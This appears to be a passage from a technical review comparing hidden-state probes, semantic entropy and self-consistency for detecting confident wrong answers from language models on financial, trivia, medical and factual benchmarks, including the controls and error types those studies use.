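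The cutoff may also need to change even when the probe still ranks answers well. For one model, the cutoff that best separated right from wrong answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. AUROC doesn't measure such shifts, but a user who flags every answer below a fixed score would need to account for them.

When Kossen and colleagues tested probes on datasets absent from their training, semantic entropy probes beat correctness probes by 2.2 to 10.5 percentage points on average, depending on the model. They suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, whereas a correctness probe may learn which subjects are hard in one dataset. This creates a trade-off for an aligned model, because the semantic entropy label transfers better but is identical for all collapsed questions.

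A probe that transfers poorly can still be useful to a company that answers one kind of question about one kind of document, which can train and test the probe on its own data. The company should retrain the probe whenever the questions or the model change, and should not describe it as a general detector of errors.

### Controls

Mishra and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels, which gave an average AUROC of 0.488. They take this to confirm that the original probes detected correctness. The result is good evidence against leaks and overfitting, but it can't rule out that the probes detected difficulty or topic instead, because shuffling breaks the link between those cues and the labels too. Where several samples come from one question, the tester should shuffle labels by whole question, so that all samples of a question share a label. Otherwise the shuffling also hides the leak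 between folds. Wang also ran placebo and transfer tests on the financial questions.

No single control covers every shortcut. The tester should run each control below on the model's own answers and calculate its score within the collapsed group.

| Control | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Keep each question and document in one fold | The score drops sharply compared with a random split |
| Choose the layer and C on training data only | The advantage disappears when the test set plays no part in the choice |
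| Shuffle labels by whole question | The score stays above 0.5 |
| Score each dataset, topic and question type separately | The combined score is high, but the separate scores are near 0.5 |
| Predict errors from answer length or task type alone | The simple rule matches the probe |
| Train on the words of the question and answer | The text classifier matches the probe |
| Train on another model's hidden states | The outside probe does as well, so the signal is probably difficulty |
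| Test on a dataset absent from training | The score falls to about 0.5 |

A probe that passes all of these checks may still detect whether the model recalled something familiar rather than whether the answer is true.

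## What probes score when all samples agree

Wang ran the most direct test, applying the same agreement rule to the models' own right and wrong answers and keeping all questions about one document in the same fold. On the unanimous answers, where self-consistency can only score 0.5, the probe scored 0.68 to 0.77 across all six combinations of model and benchmark.

### Unanimous answers to financial questions

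Wang fixed the probe's design in advance. It is a logistic regression with C = 0.1 on hidden states averaged over the answer, taken at two-thirds of the network's depth. A second probe at the same layer uses only the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. The table compares both probes with the best of the four output-level signals and with Wang's classifier trained on all four. All scores are AUROCs among unanimous answers, and the last column gives the answer probe's lead over the best single signal.

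| Benchmark and model | Wrong / all | Best single signal | Four signals combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer | Lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3-8B | 1,137 / 2,503 | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 | 0.151 (0.125 to 0.178) |
| FinQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 329 / 1,085 | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 | 0.151 (0.098 to 0.201) |
| FinQA, Gemma-2-9B | 861 / 2,141 | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 | 0.131 (0.101 to 0.160) |
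| TAT-QA, Qwen3-8B | 74 / 459 | 0.629 | 0.642 | 0.592 | 0.687 | 0.058 (−0.034 to 0.118) |
| TAT-QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 44 / 307 | 0.587 | 0.617 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.121 (−0.011 to 0.205) |
| TAT-QA, Gemma-2-9B | 72 / 434 | 0.593 | 0.602 | 0.640 | 0.684 | 0.091 (0.002 to 0.164) |

The probe's advantage on FinQA is well established. It also beats the combination of four signals by 0.120, 0.161 and 0.109, again with intervals that exclude zero. This comparison slightly favors the combination, because Wang fitted three versions of it and kept the one that scored best over all answers.

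On TAT-QA, the probe leads for all three models, but two of the three intervals for that lead include zero. The models answered the same questions, so the three results aren't independent. Each model gave only 44 to 74 wrong answers, which is too few to tell whether the probe has an advantage there.

The probe's score on FinQA drops only slightly when the test is limited to unanimous answers, from 0.786 to 0.766 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.776 to 0.755 for Gemma-2-9B. It drops more for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.764 to 0.701, which does not fit Wang's claim that the probe barely degrades. The best output-level signal for Llama-3.1-8B falls much further, from 0.705 to 0.550.

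An AUROC of 0.766 is useful for sorting answers by risk but far from a guarantee that they are correct. About 23% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers are wrong. If a reviewer checks the 5% of these answers that the probe rates riskiest, 79% of those checked are wrong, but this catches only 17% of the errors. Checking the riskiest 30% catches 60% of the errors and leaves an error rate of about 13% among the unchecked answers.

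Wang's further checks rule out several simple explanations:

- The probe might only detect refusals, such as a statement that the filing doesn't contain the figure. Without these, the leads on FinQA are 0.161, 0.156 and 0.120.
- The grader might be too generous about units. When Wang counted every match that depended on the unit as an error, the leads were 0.152, 0.180 and 0.130.
- The probe might duplicate the other confidence scores. After Wang removed the linear effect of all of them, its score still had a correlation of 0.23 to 0.38 with correctness.

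### How much of the score comes from surface features

A probe can have an AUROC above 0.5 without using anything the model learned. To measure this, Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. The copy's hidden states still depend on which words and numbers the text contains, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.625.

The probes' scores on unanimous FinQA answers look more modest when compared with the placebo instead of chance. The probe on Qwen3-8B scores 0.266 above chance but only 0.141 above the placebo. These margins are 0.255 and 0.130 for Gemma-2-9B, and 0.201 and 0.076 for Llama-3.1-8B. The margin over the placebo is about half the margin over chance for Qwen and Gemma, and under 40% of it for Llama.

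These subtractions are rough. Wang measured the placebo only with the Qwen architecture, on a pilot of 800 FinQA questions that included all answers, unanimous or not, so the placebo's score among unanimous answers alone is unknown. The pilot split the data by question and not by document, which could have raised the placebo's score, but the small training set could have lowered it.

Layer 0 provides a second baseline. Its vectors do not yet depend on context, so averaging them over the answer amounts to listing the words used. Wang reports that a layer-0 probe scores 0.62 to 0.67 in the description of the controls, but 0.67 to 0.70 in the description of the sweep over layers. Both ranges again cover all answers. Llama's 0.701 would be barely above the top of the higher range.

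On the unanimous answers, the best output-level signals scored 0.550 to 0.624, and both references scored at least as high. Part of the probe's lead over those signals may therefore come from the wording of the answers, which token probabilities and P(True) summarize poorly. A classifier trained on the text of the question and answer would be a fairer comparison, but Wang did not include one. The evidence that training matters is that, over all FinQA answers, the probe's score rises from its layer-0 level to between 0.76 and 0.79 at about two-thirds of the network's depth, then stays level.

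### Before the answer, and when the samples disagree

The probe at the end of the prompt recovers most of the advantage on FinQA. Among unanimous answers, probing after the model has written its answer instead adds 0.039 for Qwen3-8B (interval 0.017 to 0.061) and 0.040 for Gemma-2-9B (0.014 to 0.065), but nothing measurable for Llama-3.1-8B. A company could therefore send a risky question to a person before paying to generate an answer.

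Much of the signal must then be about the question rather than the particular answer. The probe may be detecting difficult questions, and another model's hidden states might work almost as well. Wang's controls don't test this.

Waiting until the model has answered before probing helps more when the samples disagree. For these answers on FinQA, the early probe scores 0.620 to 0.640 and the later one scores 0.715 to 0.730. This is expected because the prompt alone nearly determines the outcome only when the samples agree. The pattern doesn't hold for every model on TAT-QA, where the groups are small.

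The output-level signals are also more useful when samples disagree. On these questions in FinQA, the probe beats the best single signal by 0.05 to 0.06. It beats the combination of four signals by 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but by only 0.02 for the other two models, where the intervals include zero. On TAT-QA, the combination beats the probe for all three models, with the largest gap for Gemma-2-9B (0.621 to 0.543).

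### Which errors the probe ranks best

FinQA includes the correct calculation for each question, so Wang could sort the confident errors mechanically. Suppose a question asks for the percentage change in a company's revenue, which rose from 80 to 100. The correct answer is 25%. A model that reports −25% makes a sign error. One that divides by 100 and reports 20% makes a computation error, since it used the right figures in the wrong way. One that takes a figure from another year makes a selection error. A scale error is an answer that is off by a power of ten that the grader doesn't allow for.

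Each cell in the table lists the scores for Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order. The scores measure how well each detector separates that type of error from unanimous correct answers. A dash means there were fewer than 20 such errors.

| Type | Share of confident errors | Probe | Four signals combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 38% to 53% across models | 0.73 / 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.56 / 0.50 / 0.56 |
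| Selection | 38% / 27% / 35% | 0.76 / 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.68 / 0.57 / 0.69 |
| Sign | 11% / 12% / 12% | 0.76 / 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.55 / 0.47 / 0.61 |
| Scale | 4% / 3% / 4% | 0.72 / – / 0.73 | 0.73 / – / 0.68 |
| Refusal | 9% / 4% / 10% | 0.98 / – / 0.83 | 0.96 / – / 0.84 |

The probe's advantage is largest for computation and sign errors, which together make up about half or more of the errors. This is probably because once a model uses the wrong formula, every later step follows predictably, so the token probabilities look the same as in a correct solution. The advantage is smaller for selection errors, perhaps because a model that splits its probability between two rows of a table gives the chosen one a lower probability. Llama's score for sign errors is based on only about 39 answers.

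### Trivia and medical questions

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared a correctness probe with semantic entropy itself. The study is separate from the work on self-distillation but shares some of its researchers. They tested Gemma 3 4B and the instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Ministral 8B on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of open-ended medical questions.

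For each question they drew one answer at temperature 0.1, which a language model graded, and ten more at temperature 1 for the entropy. Their probe uses the last token before the answer begins. They trained it on 70% of the questions and tested it on 15%. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
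| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The probe beats semantic entropy for Qwen, ties with it for Gemma and does worse for the other two models. Each test set has only 150 questions, and the standard errors are 0.025 to 0.045, so the probe's lead of 0.044 for Qwen could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that neither detector is best for every model.

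Phillips and colleagues illustrate the collapse problem by plotting semantic entropy against the probe's score for each of Qwen's TriviaQA answers. Many answers, both right and wrong, have zero entropy. Among these, the probe's scores vary widely, and the wrong answers often have higher risk scores.

In the plot, the probe gives different scores to answers that semantic entropy ties, but any classifier with continuous inputs would do the same, even one with random weights. To show that these differences are useful, the researchers would need an AUROC for the zero-entropy answers alone, which they do not report. The rise from 0.844 to 0.910 when they added the probe is indirect evidence, because it could come from ranking the tied answers or from reordering the rest.

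Their study also shows that ties limit selective prediction, in which a system answers only when the risk score is below a threshold and otherwise abstains. Even the strictest threshold for semantic entropy accepts every collapsed question, because they all have a risk of zero. The error rate among accepted answers therefore can't fall below the rate in the collapsed group, unless the system discards some of that group at random. Self-consistency has the same floor, which would be about 23% for Qwen3-8B on FinQA.

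Phillips and colleagues observed such a floor for Ministral on BioASQ, where entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate below 15% while letting the model answer a useful share of questions. They also measured how far the error rate was from the chosen target, averaged over targets from 5% to 30%. For Ministral on BioASQ, this gap was 7.1 percentage points with semantic entropy and 6.1 with the combined score, a small difference given the size of the test set. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the combined score reduced the gap from 21.5 points to 5.7. For Qwen on TriviaQA, it increased the gap from 4.5 to 7.7, even though it ranked the answers better. A good ranking doesn't guarantee that a threshold chosen on one set of questions will give the same error rate on another.

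### Common misconceptions

The largest reported gap between probes and semantic entropy is on TruthfulQA. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 11 models and reported AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97. The probe scored 0.94 on Qwen2-7B and 0.92 on Mistral-7B, while semantic entropy scored 0.58 and 0.55. Sampled answers varied little in meaning. Average semantic entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, whereas five samples with five different meanings would give 1.61.

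The gap overstates how well a probe would do in use, because Cho and colleagues trained and tested theirs on the benchmark's supplied answers. As in Aiersilan's comparison, semantic entropy can't distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one supplied for the same question. It would score exactly 0.5 on such pairs, so its reported 0.58 and the probe's 0.94 probably come from different sets of answers.

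Cho and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave the model's own answers to future work. They did check for simple cues. A probe using only answer length scored 0.54, while the main probe still scored 0.926 on paraphrases of unseen answers.

One of their experiments does use text the model wrote. They added the probe's direction to Qwen2-7B's hidden states while it answered held-out TruthfulQA questions. Pushing the hidden states toward "correct" lowered the error rate from 56% to 52%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 61%. Random directions had almost no effect. The probe's direction therefore has some influence on the model's own answers, but the experiment doesn't measure how well it would detect errors in them.

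On ordinary questions, hidden-state probes lose their advantage over P(True). With Qwen2-7B, P(True) and a simple classifier on the hidden states scored 0.952 and 0.967 on SciQ, 0.931 and 0.963 on the fact-checking set FEVER, and 0.925 and 0.914 on CommonsenseQA. On TruthfulQA, they scored 0.477 and 0.929. The abstract of *The Confidence Manifold* extends the tie on standard questions to semantic entropy, but the supporting comparison includes only P(True).

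### Another test on repeated errors

Tan and colleagues trained small neural-network probes to distinguish correct answers from errors that a model repeated in every sample. Across four models and two datasets, SciQ and TriviaQA, these probes scored 0.75 to 0.86. The same method scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors, so repeated errors are harder to detect from hidden states too.

The first range looks better than Wang's, but Tan and colleagues required agreement only for the wrong answers, so a probe trained on their data can learn to treat signs of disagreement as evidence that an answer is correct. Reversing semantic entropy's lowest score, 0.363, would give 0.637, which gives an idea of how much this could help. The results support the view that hidden states help detect repeated errors, but Wang's scores are the better estimate of how much.

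### Probes on new kinds of questions

When Wang trained a probe on FinQA and tested it on TAT-QA, or the reverse, its score fell by 0.07 to 0.16. The transferred probe was usually worse than the output-level signals, which need no training. Both benchmarks consist of numerical questions about company filings, so even a modest change of task can remove the reason for using a probe.

Tan and colleagues found a smaller drop between SciQ and TriviaQA, from an average of 0.81 to 0.75. But the same selection rule applied to both datasets, so a probe that had learned to treat disagreement as a sign of correctness would have kept that advantage.

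Training on several datasets may help. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. When they trained probes on several datasets at once and tested them on one left out, the average rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. Their explanation is that the direction separating right from wrong answers differs between datasets, and joint training favors one that works across several. These results again come from supplied answers, so whether joint training would also help with a model's own confident errors is an open question.

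### Combining a probe with sampling

A probe and a sampling-based detector can complement each other, because the probe can rank the very answers that sampling leaves tied. Let c and w again be the shares of correct and wrong answers that are collapsed. If a tester keeps the order given by self-consistency and uses the probe only to break ties among unanimous answers, the overall AUROC rises by

cw(P − 0.5),

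where P is the probe's AUROC in the unanimous group. For Qwen3-8B on FinQA, c = 0.914, w = 0.633 and P = 0.766, so the gain is 0.154. The table applies this to all three models. Its last column is an estimate from Wang's figures, and the others are measurements over all FinQA answers.

| Model | Self-consistency | Probe | Probe and four output-level signals | Self-consistency, ties broken by probe (estimate) |
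|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.651 | 0.786 | 0.794 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.724 | 0.776 | 0.796 | 0.819 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.820 | 0.764 | 0.792 | 0.833 |

Breaking ties would produce the highest score for every model, but it would require eight extra generations per question. For Qwen3-8B, it would raise the score only about 0.02 above that of the probe alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of the score comes from self-consistency, because few wrong answers are unanimous.

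Phillips and colleagues trained a logistic regression on semantic entropy and the probe's score. The combined score beat the probe alone in all 12 model-dataset pairs, but it beat semantic entropy alone in only 5, and it did worse than semantic entropy for Llama and Ministral on every dataset. They say the combination consistently improved AUROC over entropy-based scores. This holds on average for the scores that take less compute than semantic entropy. Compared with semantic entropy itself, average AUROC rose only on TriviaQA and fell on BioASQ and MedicalQA.

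A flaw in the training procedure may explain some of these losses. Phillips and colleagues fitted the combination on the same questions as the probe. A probe nearly always scores higher on its training questions than on new ones, so the combination gives it too much weight. They acknowledge the problem and expect the effect to be mild. But for Ministral on MedicalQA, semantic entropy scored 0.772, the probe 0.569 and the combination only 0.628, as if the probe had received most of the weight. Wang avoided this problem by scoring each training answer with a probe that had not been trained on it.

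The way the two scores are put on a common scale also matters. Pawar and colleagues built a gated detector, which uses semantic entropy when the samples form several groups and a classifier on token probabilities when the samples form only one. They could not use a probe because they had no access to hidden states. On GPT-5.4, the gated detector beat the corresponding version of semantic entropy on five of seven datasets, but a simpler score that used only token probabilities beat the gated detector on six of the seven.

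The gate ranks answers using two kinds of scores that aren't comparable. The classifier outputs a probability between 0 and 1, while entropy can exceed 1 and isn't a probability of error. A unanimous answer with a classifier score of 0.6 therefore ranks as riskier than a question with an entropy of 0.5, even if it isn't. Ranking all unanimous answers as less risky than the others, or fitting one model to both scores, avoids the problem.

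Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured what hidden states add to a much stronger baseline, which combined the text of the question and answer, the answer's length and format, token probabilities, and agreement between samples. They tested it on two cybersecurity tasks with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states to the baseline raised the AUROC from 0.820 to 0.849 for Qwen and from 0.747 to 0.806 for Llama. Llama's answers usually included an explanation, and adding that explanation to the baseline shrank the gain from 0.060 to 0.039 (interval 0.026 to 0.052). The second task was to give the catalog number of a described attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that doesn't exist. Hidden states alone scored 0.944 for Qwen, but adding them to the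 baseline raised its score only from 0.989 to 0.991. The text of the catalog numbers alone scored 0.983.

These results are a reason not to judge a probe by its score alone. Li and colleagues averaged over all questions, so the results don't show that a probe adds little on collapsed questions. For Llama-3.1-8B on FinQA, the probe scores 0.701 among the unanimous answers, but breaking ties would add only 0.013 overall.

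Tan and colleagues instead had a second model, the "verifier", read the first model's answer. They trained a probe on the verifier's hidden states and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. On repeated errors, this raised the AUROC in all eight tests, by 0.015 to 0.082. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ, the original probe scored 0.825, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874, and their weighted average scored 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best weight for the original probe was zero. Even two 3-billion-parameter verifiers scored 0.813, close to the original probe's score. Much of the useful signal is therefore available to any capable model that reads the question and answer.

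### When to use each detector

The most useful number to measure first is w, the share of wrong answers on which all samples agree. Measuring it requires labeled answers, but the tester has to resample only the wrong ones. Self-consistency can't score above 1 − w/2. If a probe scores higher than that on held-out questions, it beats any sampling-based detector that treats unanimous answers as ties.

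For Qwen3-8B on FinQA, self-consistency can score at most 0.68 and the probe scores 0.786, so the probe should replace sampling. The probe also needs far less compute. For Gemma-2-9B, the limit on self-consistency is 0.78, about equal to the probe's score, but self-consistency reaches only 0.724, so the probe is again the better choice.

Wang also tested how many errors a team would find if it could review only a fixed share of answers. When the team reviews 20% of answers, choosing them by probe score finds 45% of Qwen3-8B's errors, compared with 37% for P(True) and 38% for the four signals combined. For Gemma-2-9B the figures are 44%, 32% and 38%. For Llama-3.1-8B the probe and the combination both find 38% of all errors, but the probe finds 26% of the confident errors and the combination finds 11%, which is worse than the 20% expected from choosing answers at random. The probe is therefore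 the better choice for a team concerned mainly with confident errors, even where the totals are equal.

Combining the probe with sample agreement makes sense when the system already draws several samples, or when missing an error would be worse than generating extra ones. The tester should then fit the combination on probe scores from questions outside the probe's training set, and check that it beats both the probe and sample agreement alone, since the results from Phillips and colleagues show that it may not.

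Self-consistency is the better single detector when a model rarely repeats its mistakes, as with Llama-3.1-8B on FinQA. It also beats the probe on TAT-QA for that model (0.839 to 0.751) and for Gemma-2-9B (0.770 to 0.733). It needs no labeled training data, so it is the safer choice when the questions change often or differ from those the team has labeled. But if a team uses it alone for Llama on FinQA, about one in eight errors will get the best possible self-consistency score.

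## Confident errors that probes miss

On unanimous answers to financial questions, Wang's probes scored between 0.68 and 0.77, which means they ranked a wrong answer as safer than a correct one in roughly a quarter to a third of comparisons. Some of these misses may occur because certain confident errors produce nearly the same hidden states as correct answers. If so, a probe will keep missing those errors however much data it trains on, and its average score will depend on how common they are.

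### Errors that come from a strong association

A model can answer wrongly because it has learned almost nothing about the subject, or because it has learned a strong association that doesn't fit the question. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that errors from missing knowledge produce distinctive hidden states, while errors from a misleading association produce hidden states similar to those of correct answers.

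A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". Cheang and colleagues call this an unassociated hallucination, because the answer has no strong link to the person. Barack Obama's name often appears in text with Chicago. That association helps a model with many questions about him, but it can also lead the model to say he was born in Chicago rather than Honolulu. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination. Naming Sydney as Australia's capital is probably also an associated hallucination, since the city and the country appear together so often.

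The argument draws on earlier research into how models recall facts. Early layers add information about the subject to the hidden states at the subject's tokens. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers extract an answer from it. If the same three steps produce "Chicago" whether or not it is correct, there is little reason to expect the hidden state at the last token to differ between the two cases.

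To test this, Cheang and colleagues built 12,293 unfinished sentences from the database Wikidata, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The base checkpoints of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed them with greedy decoding. For each wrong answer, the researchers then blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

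JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q).

P is the original distribution, Q is the distribution with the name blocked, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is 0 if blocking the name doesn't change the distribution. If blocking the name lowers one answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 and one other answer gains the difference, the result is 0.10. An error counts as associated if its divergence exceeds the average for correct answers. By this rule, 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's were associated.

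Using the average for correct answers as the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Many correct answers must fall below it, so an error can depend on the name as much as those answers do and still count as unassociated.

The hidden states fit the argument. At layer 25 of Llama, the last-token states of unassociated errors resembled one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. For correct answers and associated errors alike, the similarity was about 0.2, presumably because each state contained information about a different person. A measure of how well two groups separate, the silhouette coefficient, was 0.40 between unassociated errors and correct answers but 0.002 between associated errors and correct answers. (It runs from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean the groups overlap.)

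Cheang and colleagues then trained separate probes for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama and Mistral, in that order.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.92 / 0.87 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
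| Probability of the answer | 0.49 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.89 |

The abstract describes standard detection methods as ineffective on associated errors. That is fair for answer probability, but the probe on Llama's last token has a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.72, well above chance. This probe does about as well as Wang's probe on unanimous answers from Llama-3.1-8B. It used only the last layer, and a middle layer might have done better. But a probe trained on all four types of question can score higher by recognizing the type, if the model is wrong more often about some types than others.

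The table also shows that associated errors are not always confident. Agreement among samples scored 0.62, so the samples disagreed somewhat more on associated errors than on correct answers. Unassociated errors had much more spread-out output probabilities, and sampling detected most of them in these base checkpoints. If preference tuning makes a model repeat an arbitrary guess, sampling will no longer flag it, but a probe might, which would be the most favorable case for probes. Cheang and colleagues tested no aligned checkpoints, so their results don't show whether this happens.

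Associated errors make up a larger share of errors about well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least-viewed group, Llama answered 5% of questions correctly, and only about 1% of its errors were associated. In the most-viewed group, it answered 52% correctly, and 29% of its errors were associated. A probe will therefore score better on a test set full of obscure people than on the questions users are likely to ask.

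In a further experiment, they fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% refusal rate for questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that had produced them to only 33%.

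### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model can be confidently wrong on a question that it answers correctly when the prompt is worded differently. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) showed that such errors exist, and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) extended the work to more prompts and to detecting the errors.

Both studies used TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, and first checked what each model knew. In *HACK*, a model counted as knowing an answer if its greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5 were all correct. The base checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B passed this test on about 66% of TriviaQA questions and 31% to 35% of Natural Questions.

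The researchers then put an ordinary introduction, such as a request for accurate answers, before each question. Each model's greedy answer was then wrong on 3% to 14% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. For example, Llama originally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

A model can answer correctly six times without firm knowledge. Suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 and one wrong answer 0.3. At temperature 0.5, the correct answer's probability rises to 0.84, and all six answers are correct 43% of the time. The knowledge test also included three solved examples in the prompt, while the later prompts had only one. Some of the errors may therefore reflect weak knowledge or a less helpful prompt.

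Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that minimizes the number of errors classed as certain plus correct answers classed as uncertain, in a sample with equal numbers of errors and correct answers. Even with these cutoffs, 9% to 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer were classed as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. The table gives these shares for Mistral-7B before and after instruction tuning.

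| Certainty measure | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, aligned | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 22.4% | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 21.8% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 31.2% |

Confident errors became more common on both datasets when measured by semantic entropy. The two token measures showed an increase on TriviaQA but a decrease on Natural Questions. These shares understate the change in certainty because each model has its own cutoff, which rises if all its answers become more certain. The unadjusted figures in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* show the shift more plainly. With one prompt on TriviaQA, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base checkpoint and at least 0.9 in the aligned one. The comparison covers all the training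 after pretraining, so it can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

High-certainty errors also recur across prompts more than chance would predict. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, two different prompts shared an average of 25% of the aligned Mistral's high-certainty errors, compared with 10% for random sets of errors of the same size.

Probes do fairly well on errors a model makes despite knowing the answer. In *HACK*, a linear classifier trained on Llama's errors under one type of prompt lost less than five percentage points when tested under another type. This comparison partly controls for question difficulty, since the model knew the answers to all the questions. *HACK* also tested steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states to change what the model writes. A vector pointing from wrong toward correct answers fixed 13% to 21% of the TriviaQA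 errors made despite knowledge, compared with 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the models could not answer. In some of these cases, the models could apparently still retrieve the correct answer.

Simhi and colleagues measured the share of confident errors that each method caught or corrected on Natural Questions, averaged over six models. Prompting the model to reflect did worst, methods based on output certainty did better, and a logistic regression on the hidden states did better still. Raising the share of confident errors in the regression's training data to 65% gave the best result, but this improved on existing methods by only 1% to 5%.

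This ranking favors probes for two reasons. The researchers selected the errors for high certainty, which puts any method based on certainty at a disadvantage. The score also counts only errors, so a method can raise it by flagging more answers of every kind. An AUROC computed on high-certainty answers, both correct and wrong, would measure detection more fairly.

### Confident errors on PopQA

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) looked at confident errors on questions the model never answered correctly. They used 4,000 questions from PopQA, which asks factual questions about subjects of varying popularity, and aligned checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The prompt let the models reply "I don't know", which they did on 57% to 78% of questions.

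Each model gave one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.7. When none of the six was correct, Sadeghi and Becker called the error confident if at least four samples repeated the greedy answer, and uncertain if at most two did. These groups resemble error types that Orgad and colleagues had defined from 30 samples per question. In a few cases (33 to 71 per model), the greedy answer was wrong but at least one sample was correct.

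The probe uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether any of the six answers will be correct. Its AUROC is 0.92 to 0.95, but abstentions make up 68% to 92% of the cases without a correct answer, so it mostly predicts whether the model will say "I don't know". Confident and uncertain errors also had the same training label, so the probe was not directly trained to tell them apart.

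The entropy of the first answer token separated uncertain errors from confident ones better than the probe did in all three models. With a threshold that flags about 10% of correct answers, entropy flagged 78% of uncertain errors and 22% of confident ones for Llama, 63% and 24% for Qwen, and 88% and 41% for Gemma. These gaps are 56, 39 and 47 percentage points, compared with 28, 32 and 21 for the probe at a similar threshold.

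Entropy has an advantage in this comparison because it is computed from the same output probabilities that determine how often the samples repeat an answer. The comparison also doesn't test whether each method can tell confident errors from equally confident correct answers, which matters most for collapsed questions. A correctness probe might still beat entropy on that test.

Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models toward abstaining. They took the mean hidden state for questions without a correct answer, subtracted the mean for questions with one, scaled the difference to a unit vector w, and changed each hidden state h to

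h + a‖h‖w.

Here a sets the strength of the push. The table gives the resulting rise in abstentions, in percentage points, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Original answer | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +7 (845) | +3 (472) | +1 (644) |
| Uncertain error | +44 (180) | +30 (123) | +18 (328) |
| Confident error | +5 (259) | +4 (83) | +2 (576) |

Confident errors turned into abstentions about as rarely as correct answers did. Uncertain errors did so more often, partly because a push in any direction easily changes an uncertain answer. A random direction with the same effect on neutral text raised abstention on uncertain errors by 7, 9 and 1 points, and stronger random pushes also affected uncertain errors far more than confident ones.

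The steering result is weaker evidence about detection. In the main part of the same study, on truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best separated two classes of text was not the one that best changed the model's behavior. A confident error could therefore be detectable even though steering rarely turns it into an abstention. The steering direction also came mainly from abstentions, and Sadeghi and Becker did not test one estimated from wrong answers alone.

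### Sorting errors by whether rewording fixes them

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sort a model's wrong answers by asking each question again with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings. If any combination produces the correct answer, the error is a semantic illusion. The name comes from psychology, where many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah's. If no combination produces the correct answer but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, the error is classed as expressed uncertainty. If every combination produces a wrong answer without hedging, the error is a confabulation.

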